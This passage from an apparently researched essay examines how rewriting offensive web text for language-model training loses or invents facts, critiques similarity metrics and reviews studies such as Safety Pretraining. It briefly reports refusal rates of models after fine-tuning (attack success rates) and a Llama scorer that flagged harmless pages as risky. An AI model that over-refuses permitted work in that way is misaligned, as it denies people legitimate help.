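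A system can also do well on both measures without rewriting anything. In a 2021 study, Dementieva and colleagues replaced each toxic Russian sentence with the most similar harmless sentence from a large collection. The replacements usually had little to do with the originals, and the average word overlap was only 0.07. Yet 91 per cent of them counted as harmless, the average cosine was 0.85, and the joint score was 0.22, almost as high as the best trained model's 0.23. The cosine was this high partly because the method selected sentences by cosine, and partly because the embeddings were just averages of word vectors. Newer embeddings are better, but the experiment shows that high similarity can be weak evidence of preserved meaning when a system has selected its output for similarity.

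The same problem affects the joint score. Pesaranghader and colleagues ran 16 prompts on each sentence and kept the output with the highest joint score. This raised the average joint score from 0.77 to 0.89, while human rewrites scored 0.66. Some of the gain may be real, but a developer can't tell how much, because the researchers used the same formula to choose the outputs and to grade them.

### What annotators count as preserved

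Researchers test automatic scores against human judgements, which depend on the instructions annotators receive. In the instructions printed in the 2023 study by Dementieva and colleagues, a rewrite matches the original if it "fully preserves the content", but annotators must allow changes that are inevitable in detoxification, such as "idiot" becoming "person" or "individual". Other partial losses count as a mismatch, so "I want to eat" does not match "I want to eat and sleep".

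The instructions on toxicity are also lenient: they classify open aggression and swearing as toxic but allow covert aggression and sarcasm. A rewrite that began "The geniuses who run the 14 bus" would therefore be rated inoffensive, and would probably also be judged to preserve the original content.

These rules suit comment moderation better than training data, because they don't count some of the loss that a developer may want to measure. For example, if a rewriter drops the bus post's sentence about useless morons, an annotator could reasonably call the loss inevitable.

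Three annotators applied the rules to 50 sentences for each system. They agreed less about content (0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about toxicity (0.74) or fluency (0.71). They judged that the BART model had preserved the content of 96 per cent of the English sentences. A system that translated Russian sentences into English, detoxified them and translated them back preserved the content of only 56 per cent. The 96 per cent figure is encouraging, but it doesn't count the losses that the rules allow.

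In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) asked annotators whether a rewrite and its original had a similar meaning, yes or no. To judge toxicity, the annotators picked the more toxic of the two, so a rewrite that was still offensive got full marks if it was less offensive than the original.

Protasov and colleagues also gave language models a prompt with example pairs of texts that do and do not mean the same thing. In the prompt, an obscene question about why someone behaves badly counts as equivalent to "Why do you act so bad?", but calling a political party a gang of idiots does not count as equivalent to "They just dont know their stuff". The second rewrite keeps the complaint about incompetence but no longer names the party. A stricter or looser annotator could plausibly judge either pair differently.

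### How well automatic scores agree with people

Protasov and colleagues made the broadest comparison of automatic scores with human judgement. They used the results of a 2024 competition in which 20 systems detoxified sentences in nine languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. Native speakers judged the rewrites of 100 sentences per language, about 16,600 pairs in all.

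In all nine languages, the competition's own joint score agreed with human ratings less than either alternative the researchers proposed. One reason was its measure of fluency, which counted the sequences of letters that a rewrite shared with a human-written one. In seven of the languages, including English, this measure had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency. XCOMET, a group of models built to grade translations, did much better. One joint score agreed best with human ratings in five languages, and a simpler one did in the other four.

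Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had the highest correlation with human judgements of content preservation in five languages. In six languages, a variant that also compared the rewrite with a human-written one matched human judgements better than prompted language models did, even GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. A small Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task was at or near the top in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian.

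These results don't show that cosine similarity detects changed facts. The annotators gave yes-or-no answers about short comments, many of which contain few facts. Protasov and colleagues also suspect that the annotators favoured rewrites that stayed close to the original wording, and such rewrites also tend to get high cosine similarity scores. XCOMET compares each output with a rewrite by a person, and nobody has such rewrites for billions of web pages.

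In a 2023 study of Russian, Dementieva and colleagues calculated how closely an older set of measures and a new one correlated with human judgements of rewrites of 850 toxic sentences.

| Measure | Older version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Style accuracy | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Content similarity | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Fluency | −0.01 | 0.35 |
| Joint score | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The older content measure was the cosine similarity between embeddings, and the new one is a classifier trained to recognise paraphrases. Content remained the hardest of the three to measure. The older similarity score also correlated at −0.32 with human judgements of style, so people were more likely to find a rewrite toxic when the score rated it as closer to the original.

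The new content measure is much better at comparing systems than at judging single texts. Its ranking of systems by how well they preserved content had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ranking, so a developer could use it to choose a rewriter. On individual texts the correlation was only 0.24, so the measure would be a poor way to find bad rewrites and discard them before training.

### Why a high similarity can hide a changed fact

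As Cao's experiments showed, embeddings often miss a negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) states that the standard definition of similarity depends mainly on topic and does not cover negation, which may be one reason.

A wrong number should be just as hard to notice. If a rewriter changes 10.15 to 10.50 in the bus post, the topic and nearly every word stay the same. A rewrite can also reverse the attitude of a text while keeping most of its wording. In 2021, one of Dementieva and colleagues' small Russian models turned an insult into a compliment by rewriting "I'm adding you to the list of buttheads" as "I'm adding you to the list of people who contribute to this thread".

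*Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) measured how many facts can be missing or distorted in a text that still has a high similarity score. The researchers deleted some of the words in a text and had a language model reconstruct it from the rest. Four annotators, three of whom also co-wrote the paper, then checked 54 reconstructions without knowing how much each text had been cut. They labelled three to five facts per text as preserved, distorted or missing.

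When half of the text remained, about half of the facts survived. When a tenth remained, only 3 per cent did, yet these reconstructions still had a BERTScore of about 0.84. BERTScore is a common measure that matches each word of one text with the most similar word of the other. Across all 54 texts, it had a correlation of 0.78 with the share of facts preserved, so it was useful for distinguishing light damage from heavy damage, but a score of 0.84 did not mean that most of the content had survived.

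The results of *DetoxLLM* also suggest that BERTScore has a narrow range, which makes a large difference in similarity look minor. The average cosine similarity between originals and rewrites was 0.82 for the ParaDetox model and 0.41 for one of the new models, but their BERTScores were 0.97 and 0.90.

Researchers can train embeddings to respond more strongly to negation, but this doesn't necessarily help detect other losses of meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses triples such as "I will go to school", "I will probably go to school" and "I will not go to school". The training pulls the sentence with "probably" towards the plain one, since their meanings are closer, and pushes the negated one away. An embedding trained this way might therefore catch a rewrite that reversed a claim but still give a high score to one that deleted "probably".

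### What rewrites lose

The table gives an example of each main kind of loss. The church example comes from a prompt by Yu and colleagues, and the list example is the Russian one above. The examples about the parasite, the rabbis and the women come from the 2023 study by Dementieva and colleagues. The last two are invented.

| What is lost | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Named facts | The Catholic Church welcomes unrepentant rapists more than married gay people | "The church is full of unrighteous people" |
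| Intensity | "He is a [obscenity] parasite" | "He is not good" |
| Sarcasm | Israeli rabbis "never say" [obscenity] | "Because Israeli rabbis don't say bad things" |
| Speaker's stance | "I'm adding you to the list of buttheads" | The list of people who contribute to the thread |
| Target group | An obscene question about what else "you women" need | "what else do you need?" |
| Dialect | "They be changing that damn timetable" | "They are changing the timetable" |
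| Hedges | "Pretty sure those idiots cut the late bus in March" | "The company cut the late bus in March" |

Most of the real examples come from small, older models, and a large model would avoid some of these mistakes. But Yu and colleagues included the church example in their prompt as a model answer. In the same prompt, they instruct the rewriter to preserve "the original viewpoint and emotional tone". The example drops the word "Catholic" and replaces a specific accusation of hypocrisy with a general remark about sin, so even a capable rewriter that followed it closely would learn to discard claims.

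Intensity is hard to separate from content. "He is not good" is milder than "parasite", but it also drops the claim that the man lives off other people. In another example from the 2023 study, a system that translated the text into Russian and back turned an accusation that some people were "two faced" into "They are bad people". A reader could look for evidence that someone is two-faced but has almost nothing to check when the claim is only that they are bad.

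A rewrite can keep most of a sarcastic sentence's words and still lose the sarcasm. The writer of the sentence about rabbis probably meant that they do say such things, and the obscenity helps to signal this. Without it, the sentence could be read as a sincere defence of the rabbis. A toxicity classifier would probably score the rewrite as less toxic, and the annotators' rule allowing sarcasm doesn't help if they no longer notice any.

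A rewriter that puts dialect into standard English can change what the text claims. In African-American English, "They be changing that timetable" means that they change it regularly, whereas "They are changing the timetable" describes one change happening now. Deleting a hedge can similarly present a rumour as fact, and it could also affect how confident a model trained on the text sounds.

Sometimes the rewriter keeps the criticism but changes its target. In one human-written example from a prompt by Pesaranghader and colleagues, a comment calling someone "as dumb as a rock" becomes "That is not very smart," which criticises something the person said or did instead of insulting the person.

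### Texts that nobody can detoxify

The crowd workers for ParaDetox could decline to rewrite a sentence if the meaning itself was offensive. *DetoxLLM* calls such texts non-detoxifiable and tries to detect them automatically. It trains its rewriter to aim for harmless text even when that changes the meaning. A second model then compares the two versions and warns the user if their meanings differ. A developer preparing training data could use the same warning to select originals for a different treatment, such as labelling or deletion.

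The researchers trained the second model because general paraphrase detectors weren't good enough for detoxified text. But the training labels came from ChatGPT, which had also written the rewrites. *LLM in the Loop* similarly uses one model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite a hateful sentence and then to judge, yes or no, whether the rewrite preserves the meaning. If the model misinterprets a sarcastic comment when rewriting it, it may well make the same mistake when checking. The paper also requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, but a rewrite that negates the original can easily pass that test.

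Hatred expressed without rude words is even harder to rewrite. Yu and colleagues say that their rewriter handles it badly and that even human annotators sometimes miss it. A rewriter may therefore leave such a text almost unchanged, and if the classifier also fails to detect the hatred, the result will score as a success with excellent similarity to the original.

### The Duluth caption, fact by fact

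The lynching caption in *Safety Pretraining* shows how much a rewrite can lose when the original contains no insults. Maini and colleagues chose this example to demonstrate that their method works. The table compares the facts in the caption with the parent-child conversation that replaced it.

| Fact in the caption | What the rewrite has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is a postcard | A postcard "from a long time ago" | Kept |
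| It shows a lynching | The word "lynchings", explained as "very hurtful things" | Kept, but vague |
| It happened in Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" | Lost |
| It happened in 1920 | "a long time ago" | Lost |
| There were three victims | "some people" | Lost |
| The victims were Black | A general mention of racism | Implied at most |
| Two are hanging and the third is on the ground | People "hanging from trees" | Changed |
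| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs | Nothing | Lost |

The rewrite preserves only the first fact accurately. It adds trees, but the mob in Duluth hanged the men from a light pole. The printed excerpt ends before the conversation does, so later lines may restore some of the details. But a model trained only on these lines could not learn where or when the event happened, or how many people died.

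The parent adds moral commentary, blaming "a lack of understanding and respect" among other things. This may be good for a child, but none of it is in the caption.

The souvenir trade is probably the most serious omission, because leaving it out changes the meaning of the rest of the story. According to the caption, pictures of murdered people were popular, which suggests that many ordinary Americans approved of lynching or at least found it entertaining. In the rewrite, "some people" did hurtful things because they didn't believe in equality. A reader could easily conclude that lynching was the work of a few cruel individuals.

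The prompts contain no instructions to make these cuts. The one for parent-child conversations even includes an instruction to discuss the original ideas "without omitting them". Maini and colleagues knew that omissions were a risk because their early prompts produced text that skipped critical details. They asked GPT-4o what was missing from the rewrites and revised the prompts until the rewrites kept more of the facts. But it is hard to mention a popular trade in photographs of corpses when every sentence has to be safe for middle-school children, and the rewriter seems to have left it out for that reason.

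A single example can't show how often the rewriter loses facts. That would require making the same comparison for a random sample of documents.

### Checking facts instead of similarity

One way to automate the comparison is question answering. A language model generates questions that can be answered from the original, then tries to answer them using only the rewrite. For the Duluth caption, the questions might include where the lynching happened and how many victims there were, and the rewrite contains neither answer. For the bus post, a question about whether the company announced the change could catch the reversed version that scored best on similarity. The model should also generate questions from the rewrite and try to answer them from the original. If one of these was what the victims were hanging from, the original caption would not contain the answer, which would show the developer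 that the rewriter had added something.

Another way is to test for entailment in both directions, by asking whether each text must be true if the other is. If the original does not entail the rewrite, the rewriter has added or changed something, such as the trees. If the rewrite does not entail the original, something is missing, such as the year.

A strict version of this test would reject most good detoxifying rewrites. The neutral version of the bus post doesn't entail that the staff are useless morons, so it fails in the second direction. A developer would have to split the original into claims, decide which ones the rewriter may drop, and test the rest one at a time. Recontextualized text would always fail in the first direction, because the rewriter adds commentary on purpose. For that text, it is more useful to check whether each factual claim of the original is still present.

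The closest evidence on how well such checks work comes from other kinds of rewriting. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, a human count of facts found damage that BERTScore missed. Most of the lost facts were absent rather than wrong, and the language model invented things less often than automatic measures suggested. An automatic check could therefore report additions that aren't there. If detoxifying rewriters behave similarly, a developer should look mainly for omissions, which are also harder to notice because the rewrite still reads well.

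Training a measure specifically to judge meaning helps too. *DETECT* (2025) introduces one for simplified German text. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of how well the meaning was preserved, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.31 for BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences. But when it was wrong about meaning, it usually gave a high score to a text that people had rated low. It was also less reliable when the simplified text omitted or paraphrased content, which detoxifying rewriters routinely do.

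Having people check each fact is probably the most trustworthy method, but it is slow. The compression study needed 1,062 judgements for its 54 texts. A developer could check a few hundred rewrites this way, which would be enough to estimate how often a rewriter loses facts and to test whether an automatic check finds the same losses. The developer would then have to rely on the automatic check for the rest of the corpus.

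## Does the model still learn the facts that the offensive text contained?

Comparing a rewrite with its original shows which facts a model could learn from the rewrite, but finding out which ones it does learn requires training a model on the rewrites and questioning it about the originals. Jiang and colleagues did this with messages from /pol/, 4chan's politics board.

### Training on rewritten 4chan messages

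The researchers took 100,000 random threads from a published archive of the board and picked one message and one reply to it from each. Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's larger models, rewrote every pair. For comparison, the same model made up 100,000 short online exchanges on harmless subjects, such as geocaching and the sound of old printers.

The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 for the originals to 0.13 for the rewrites, which is close to the 0.14 average for the harmless made-up exchanges.

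The rewrites were also about as varied as the originals. Models that invent text from scratch tend to repeat the same subjects and phrases. On average, two invented exchanges shared about three times as many two-word sequences as two original ones (0.012 against 0.0037 on a standard measure of overlap), while two rewrites scored 0.0038. Gemini evidently didn't replace the board's posts with a set of stock replies, but varied rewrites can still have lost a lot of facts.

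Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Flash 8B, a much smaller Gemini model, on the rewrites and tested it with 5,000 questions about facts in the original messages. It got 92 per cent right. According to a summary of their paper on the website AICatNews, the model scored 88 per cent before fine-tuning. If that figure is correct, the model could already answer about 4,400 of the questions, from earlier training or by guessing, and fine-tuning added about 200 correct answers, a third of the 600 it had got wrong.

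A rise of four points on 5,000 questions is unlikely to be chance, but it may not all reflect new knowledge, because fine-tuning also changed how the model writes. When the researchers had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge whether replies came from an AI, it failed to recognise 4 per cent of the model's replies before fine-tuning and 31 per cent after. A model that has picked up the habits of forum users may also answer quiz questions more briefly, which could make its answers easier to mark as correct.

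### Problems with the quiz

Gemini wrote the quiz in the same response as the rewrites. Following the prompt, it listed the true facts in each pair of messages, turned each fact into a question and answer, and then rewrote the messages while preserving those facts. The quiz therefore covers only the facts on Gemini's list, which the rewrite was meant to preserve. If the list omitted a name or a date, the rewrite might omit it too, and the quiz would not detect the loss.

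Gemini also had to decide which facts were true, which is easiest for facts it already knew. It might have left out claims it couldn't check, such as the new departure time of the 14 bus. A model can learn such a fact only from the post, so the quiz probably omits many of the facts for which rewriting matters most.

The printed questions suggest the same thing. One message compares a novelist's books to the Grand Slam menu at Denny's, and the question is which restaurant has that menu. Another question is whether people generally consider the weather in California good. Flash 8B hardly needed 4chan data to answer either question. In a third message, a poster predicts that multinational mining companies would respond to a tax by moving their operations to Africa. The question is where such companies operate, and the expected answer is "Africa", so a model that correctly answered "Australia"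 could be marked wrong.

Jiang and colleagues did not report quiz scores for a model fine-tuned on the raw messages, or on only the messages that a toxicity filter would keep. Their experiment shows that a model can learn facts from the messages after they are rewritten. But without a score for the raw messages, we don't know how much there was to learn, so we can't tell what share of the facts the model still learns.

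### A better-controlled test with private information

Jiang and colleagues included a raw-text comparison in another experiment, on privacy. They had an older Gemini model make up 10,000 companies, each with a description, a current chief executive and an incoming one. They treated the incoming executive's identity as private and everything else as public. A commercial service that detects personal information redacted one copy of the data, and Gemini rewrote another, replacing only the private details. The researchers then fine-tuned the same small model separately on the original data and on each altered copy, and asked each resulting model for the names of companies and executives.

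| Training data | Accuracy on public facts | Accuracy on private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Redacted by the detection service | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rewritten by Gemini | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The companies don't exist, so the model could not have known the answers beforehand. When trained on the rewrites, it answered about 78 per cent as many public questions correctly as when trained on the originals. The detection service removed people's names, private or not, and the model learned nothing useful from what was left.

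It is unclear why rewriting lowered accuracy on public facts. Gemini may have altered some names that it should have left alone. In one printed example, it changed "Anantara Consulting" to "Anantara-Consulting". That change is trivial, but a bigger one would teach the model the wrong name.

The result is probably optimistic for offensive text. In these records, each private name has its own field, so a rewriter can replace it without changing anything else. An insult is often in the same sentence as a claim, or even in the same word, as with "moron", which both insults someone and claims they are unintelligent.

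### What happens to facts when ordinary pages are rephrased?

Developers also rewrite web pages that aren't offensive, to get clearer prose and more training text. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) introduced WRAP, a method in which a language model rewrites each passage in several styles, including questions and answers. Developers do this partly because quality filters have become very strict. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-CC* that some recent web datasets leave out 90 per cent of the available text, and they use rephrasing to make up some of the lost quantity.

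Rephrasing can make discarded text useful. *Recycling the Web* (2025) mixes good web pages with rewritten ones. Models trained on the mix did at least as well as models trained on twice as many good pages. About 82 per cent of the rewritten documents in the best mixes came from pages that developers would normally discard.

More computation doesn't explain the improvement either. *RePro* (2025) trained a rephraser to stay faithful to its sources and tested its output against a control that used the same total computation. The control model made four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens of a web sample. The model trained with rephrased text still did better in all five groups of tasks.

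These results are encouraging for rewriting offensive text instead of deleting it, but a better average score doesn't mean that the model learned what was on the discarded pages. In *Recycling the Web*, the quality of a rewrite barely correlated with the quality of its original (a rank correlation of 0.18). The rewriter may be good at turning clumsy writing into clear prose. It may also be adding content from its own knowledge, in which case the new model is learning partly from the rewriter rather than the page.

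Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, compared how well three ways of rewriting Wikipedia articles preserve individual facts: WRAP with four styles, the five prompts from *Nemotron-CC*, and their own method, AFCS. In AFCS, a language model extracts the facts from an article and checks each one against its source passage. It then writes new text about one fact at a time, using the surrounding passage as context. The table gives the percentage of facts that appeared in the rewritten text.

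| Facts in the original | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| In articles with 1–19 facts | 82.2 | 83.5 | 90.3 |
| In articles with 20–99 facts | 82.6 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| In articles with 100 or more facts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 82.5 |
| In lists and tables | 72.9 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| About people, places and organisations mentioned in passing | 73.4 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Exact dates | 72.5 | 78.1 | 80.8 |

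WRAP lost nearly two fifths of the facts in the densest articles, despite rewriting each passage in four styles. Wang and colleagues read 200 missing facts and found common patterns. The rewriter might mention an award but not who won it each year, or reduce an exact date to the year. It also tended to drop people and places that the article mentioned only once or twice.

The comparison may favor AFCS because it starts from a list of extracted facts, and Wang and colleagues treat the percentages as a diagnosis rather than an exact measurement. But the drop between short and dense articles also appears within WRAP and Nemotron-CC. This drop matters for offensive text because a toxicity filter removes many long documents, and a rewriter is more likely to lose facts from a book chapter with a few obscenities than from a two-line forum post.

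Wang and colleagues then continued pretraining two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of each kind of rewrite. SimpleQA has short factual questions with a single correct answer, PopQA has questions about both famous and obscure subjects, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from different articles. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the smaller model, then the larger one.

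| Extra training | SimpleQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 / 5.9 | 23.1 / 29.2 | 27.8 / 34.5 |
| WRAP | 4.0 / 7.1 | 25.7 / 32.5 | 27.1 / 35.1 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.0 / 6.8 | 26.4 / 33.0 | 27.4 / 34.6 |
| AFCS | 5.6 / 9.1 | 29.8 / 37.2 | 29.8 / 35.4 |

All three kinds of rewrite improved recall on SimpleQA and PopQA, and AFCS helped most. Part of its advantage may come from presenting the same fact several times in different formats. But when Wang and colleagues used the same rewriter to generate text from whole paragraphs or larger chunks, single facts still worked better. So the model seems to learn somewhat less when the rewriter chooses what to mention.

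The scores don't show whether rewrites teach facts better or worse than the originals, because the table has no model trained on unaltered Wikipedia for the same 20 billion tokens. Both models had also probably been trained on much of Wikipedia already, and it is easier to reinforce a fact that a model has partly learned than to teach it a new one.

Jiang and colleagues' prompt uses a simple version of the same idea by having Gemini list the facts before it rewrites the messages. A developer could also have a different model make the list, and have it include doubtful claims.

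Developers who rephrase text to improve its quality can also keep the original page. In the best mixes in *Recycling the Web*, about 18 per cent of the rewritten documents appeared alongside their originals, so a fact missing from one of those rewrites was still available. Keeping the original of an offensive text would put the insults back into the training data, so the rewrite has to replace it. Any fact the rewriter drops is then lost unless another page contains it.

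### How often do rewriters invent things?

Some of the rewritten 4chan messages contain claims that the originals did not. One poster wrote that even the most efficient electric motors can't match diesel engines for torque, but added "maybe in another few years". Gemini's version also says that "the technology is improving rapidly", which turns a vague guess into a statement about the present.

Another poster claimed that England has "49% leftists" and that none of them voted for Brexit. The rewrite says that 49 per cent of voters "identify as left-leaning", as if the number came from a survey, and repeats the false claim that none of them voted for Brexit. Gemini kept this claim even though the prompt instructed it to preserve true facts, and the claim is probably more convincing in the rewrite than in an angry post.

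Gemini's rewrite of a reply about immigration referred to people from "Slavic, Chinese, and other European countries". The original named two groups with words that Jiang and colleagues blanked out in print, followed by "and other Europeans". Whatever those words were, the rewrite wrongly puts China in Europe. A model that has to infer what slang or slurs refer to can easily introduce such mistakes.

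In the privacy experiment, the researchers asked Gemini to invent facts, and it replaced each incoming executive's name with a fictional one, such as Isabella Rodriguez for Samuel Chen. A model trained on this data may well answer "Isabella Rodriguez" when asked who the next chief executive is. Its accuracy of 0.00 on private facts shows only that it no longer gives the real name.

Rewriters also change facts that nobody asked them to change. Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini on pairs of sentences that contained the same long number. In one sentence the number was private, such as a passport number, and in the other it was harmless, such as the volume of a lake on Mars. Gemini replaced 99 per cent of the private numbers, but 20 per cent of the numbers it replaced were harmless. If there were equally many sentences of each kind, it altered about a quarter of the harmless numbers. The researchers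 designed the sentences to be easy to confuse, so the rate in ordinary text should be much lower. Smaller models made more of these mistakes, but fine-tuning Flash 8B on 10,000 examples made it better than the larger Gemini.

There is little direct evidence on how often detoxifying rewriters invent facts. Studies of synthetic training text suggest that it depends on how closely the model has to follow a source. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) has a model write new documents inspired by existing ones, which leaves much more room for invention than paraphrasing does. A language model judged 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic documents from each experiment. It found factual errors in 1.8 per cent of the real ones, compared with 15.1 per cent of the synthetic ones in a smaller experiment and 8.7 per cent in a larger one. About a third of the documents made no claims that the judge could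 call true or false. Among the rest, the error rates were about 3 per cent for real documents, and 23 and 13 per cent for synthetic ones.

EntiGraph, which has a language model write about the connections between people, places and things in an article, did much better in a small manual check. For *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), researchers read 150 of its sentences. Roughly half were subjective, and almost all of the other 75 or so were factual. The articles were fairly simple, though, and the researchers warn that the model might invent more when the source is harder, such as a research paper. A 4chan thread is also hard to follow, for reasons such as irony and missing context.

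*It's All Training* (2026) criticises EntiGraph because it can introduce claims that aren't in the source, and warns that a model trained on synthetic text also learns the writer's inventions. This is compatible with the check by hand, because a sentence can be true even if it isn't in the source. The new model then learns a fact that came from the rewriter's knowledge rather than the original text. A developer measuring what rewriting preserves should count such additions separately.

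Training can make a rewriter more faithful. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares a small Olmo model before and after training with a reward for faithfulness. Before training, the model tended to replace a page with generic advice or a summary. Afterwards, it stayed much closer to the content, and adding a reward for text that helps the new model learn made it include more facts. *It's All Training* instead ties every fact that the model should memorise to a real Wikipedia passage. Tying facts to the source text works less well for abusive posts, because a faithful rewrite repeats any factual errors in the post.

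### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would insert invented facts, like those in the privacy test, into real abusive threads. Researchers could make up several thousand checkable facts, such as the timetables of bus routes that don't exist, and write them in the posters' own style. Some facts should be the main point of a post, and others should be passing mentions, exact times or entries in a list, because rewriters lose these most often. Each fact would have to appear in several posts, since models often fail to learn a fact that appears only once in the training data.

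People would write the quiz from the original threads before the rewriter ran. The researchers would then train several models from scratch on the same ordinary web text, adding a different version of the threads to each model's training data.

| Version of the threads | What the quiz score would show |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | How much a model can learn from the originals |
| Deleted, with ordinary text in their place | How many answers a model can guess |
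| Rewritten | How much a model can learn from the rewrites |
| Rewritten, but without the invented facts | Whether the style of the rewrites affects the score |

If A is the share of questions a model answers correctly, the share of learnable facts that rewriting preserves is

R = (A_rewritten − A_deleted) / (A_unaltered − A_deleted)

If R is 0, rewriting is no better than deletion, and if R is 1, the model learns as much as it would from the unaltered threads. For the public facts in the privacy test, R is 0.25 / 0.32, or 0.78, if we use the redacted copy in place of deletion. For the 4chan quiz, we can use the untrained model's reported score of 0.88 as A_deleted, but we don't know A_unaltered. R would be 0.8 if a model trained on the raw messages scored 0.93, and 0.4 if it scored 0.98.

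R could exceed 1, because a model may learn a fact more easily from a clear sentence than from a rant. The researchers should use only one rewrite per post, because with several, as in AFCS, R would also reflect the effect of repetition. They should also train each model more than once to tell a real difference from chance. Training this many models is feasible if they are fairly small. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares rephrasing prompts, rewriters and source texts by training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination.

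The quiz should also include questions about details that appear only in the rewrites. If a model answers with the rewriter's inventions, it has come to believe them. General tests such as TriviaQA and MMLU, which Maini and colleagues used in *Safety Pretraining*, can't replace the quiz because a model can learn most of their answers from other pages.

Tests with invented facts can measure how well rewriting preserves information, but not how much information real offensive text contains. To measure that, the researchers would have to sample facts from real abusive threads and search the rest of the training data for each one. If nearly all of them appear elsewhere, the model loses little knowledge when the threads are deleted, even if R is close to 1.

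## Is rewriting better than removal in pretraining?

*Safety Pretraining* is the fullest comparison of rewriting and removal in pretraining. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of the same corpus. The model trained on both safe text and rewritten versions of unsafe text complied with fewer harmful requests than the one trained only on safe text. But the rewrites also contained a lot of moral instruction, and in a later experiment by another group, rewriting did worse than removal.

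The researchers measured whether a model helps with harmful requests, such as requests for malware, not whether it uses insults or slurs, so their results are only indirect evidence about offensive language.

### Scoring text from 0 to 5

GPT-4o-mini first scored a sample of web pages with a written rubric. Each page got the highest score that any part of it deserved.

| Score | Examples from the rubric | Treatment |
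|---|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful language, no adult themes or violence | Keep |
| 1 | "Damn", a passing reference to alcohol | Rewrite |
| 2 | Minor personal insults, medical advice without a disclaimer | Rewrite |
| 3 | Stereotypes about social groups, moderate violence | Rewrite |
| 4 | Slurs, strong profanity, conspiracy theories | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, private details about a person | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

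The scale measures how suitable a page is for a general audience, so much of the text that the researchers rewrote was not offensive. The post about the 14 bus would probably get a 2 for its insults, but a polite page of amateur tax advice would probably get a 2 as well.

Scoring the whole corpus of 600 billion tokens required cheaper models, so Maini and colleagues used a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and a small classifier built on text embeddings. They took the higher of the two scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible. On about 3,000 test texts, the combination missed only 5 per cent of those GPT-4o-mini had rated unsafe, but it also flagged 26 per cent of those rated safe. It gave 269 texts a 4 or 5, but GPT-4o-mini had scored only 67 of them that high.

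GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes too, and the proportions may differ in the full corpus. If they are similar, the "safe" version lost about a quarter of its harmless text, and many of the pages that became refusals were not especially harmful.

The researchers rejected the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as a scorer because it exaggerated risks. It gave a score of 4 to a student's article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". They then used the same model to do the rewriting, which may have led to some unnecessary warnings in the rewritten text.

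### Rewrites, refusals and moral lessons

For pages scored 1 to 3, Llama received one of twelve prompts at random. These are the prompts for middle-school audiences that turned the Duluth caption into a family conversation.

The researchers used Llama to turn each page with a score of 4 or 5 into a conversation in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. To take an invented example, a page on how to frighten a family into moving away might become a conversation in which someone asks for help with a threatening letter, and the other person declines and suggests talking to a mediator. Llama then turned these conversations into short articles about ethics, written like pages from an educational website.

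Little of the original page is likely to survive this process, and the prompts include no instruction to keep its facts. In effect, the researchers deleted the worst text and replaced it with new lessons on the same subjects. Only the treatment of text scored 1 to 3 tests whether rewriting is better than removal.

### Compliance with harmful requests

All the models then went through instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards they refused nearly all harmful requests. The model pretrained on raw data complied with only 1.6 per cent of them, so the other models had little room to do better.

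To test how durable the refusals were, the researchers fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Such training often weakens a model's refusals, even though the problems are harmless. The researchers then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, on four standard sets of requests.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
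|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Only text with score 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Score 0 and rewrites of scores 1–3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 23.0% | −2.1 |

Removing the unsafe text made the model worse than leaving it in, while adding the rewrites made it better than either. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, lowering the rate to 20.0 per cent. But their charts show 23.0 per cent, and with either figure the gain from moral education was the smallest of the three.

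### Why might safe data produce a less safe model?

Maini and colleagues think a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. They compare pretraining to a child's education, in which teachers explain subjects such as violence and injustice instead of avoiding them. In the 4chan experiment, a model trained on abusive text was easier to steer away from it, which is consistent with their view.

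This could explain why the model trained on safe text did worse than the one trained on raw text. It explains the benefit of the rewrites less well, because the rewriter had to make every sentence suitable for children, so the rewrites contain almost no actual abuse or dangerous instructions. They do contain discussions of harmful subjects, with reasons to avoid them, and those reasons may help the model.

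The safe version also lacked a lot of harmless text that the scorers had flagged by mistake. Removing the same amount of text at random from the raw corpus would have shown whether losing that text mattered. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* included a control of this kind, but the comparison in *Safety Pretraining* did not.

### Did the rewrites preserve knowledge?

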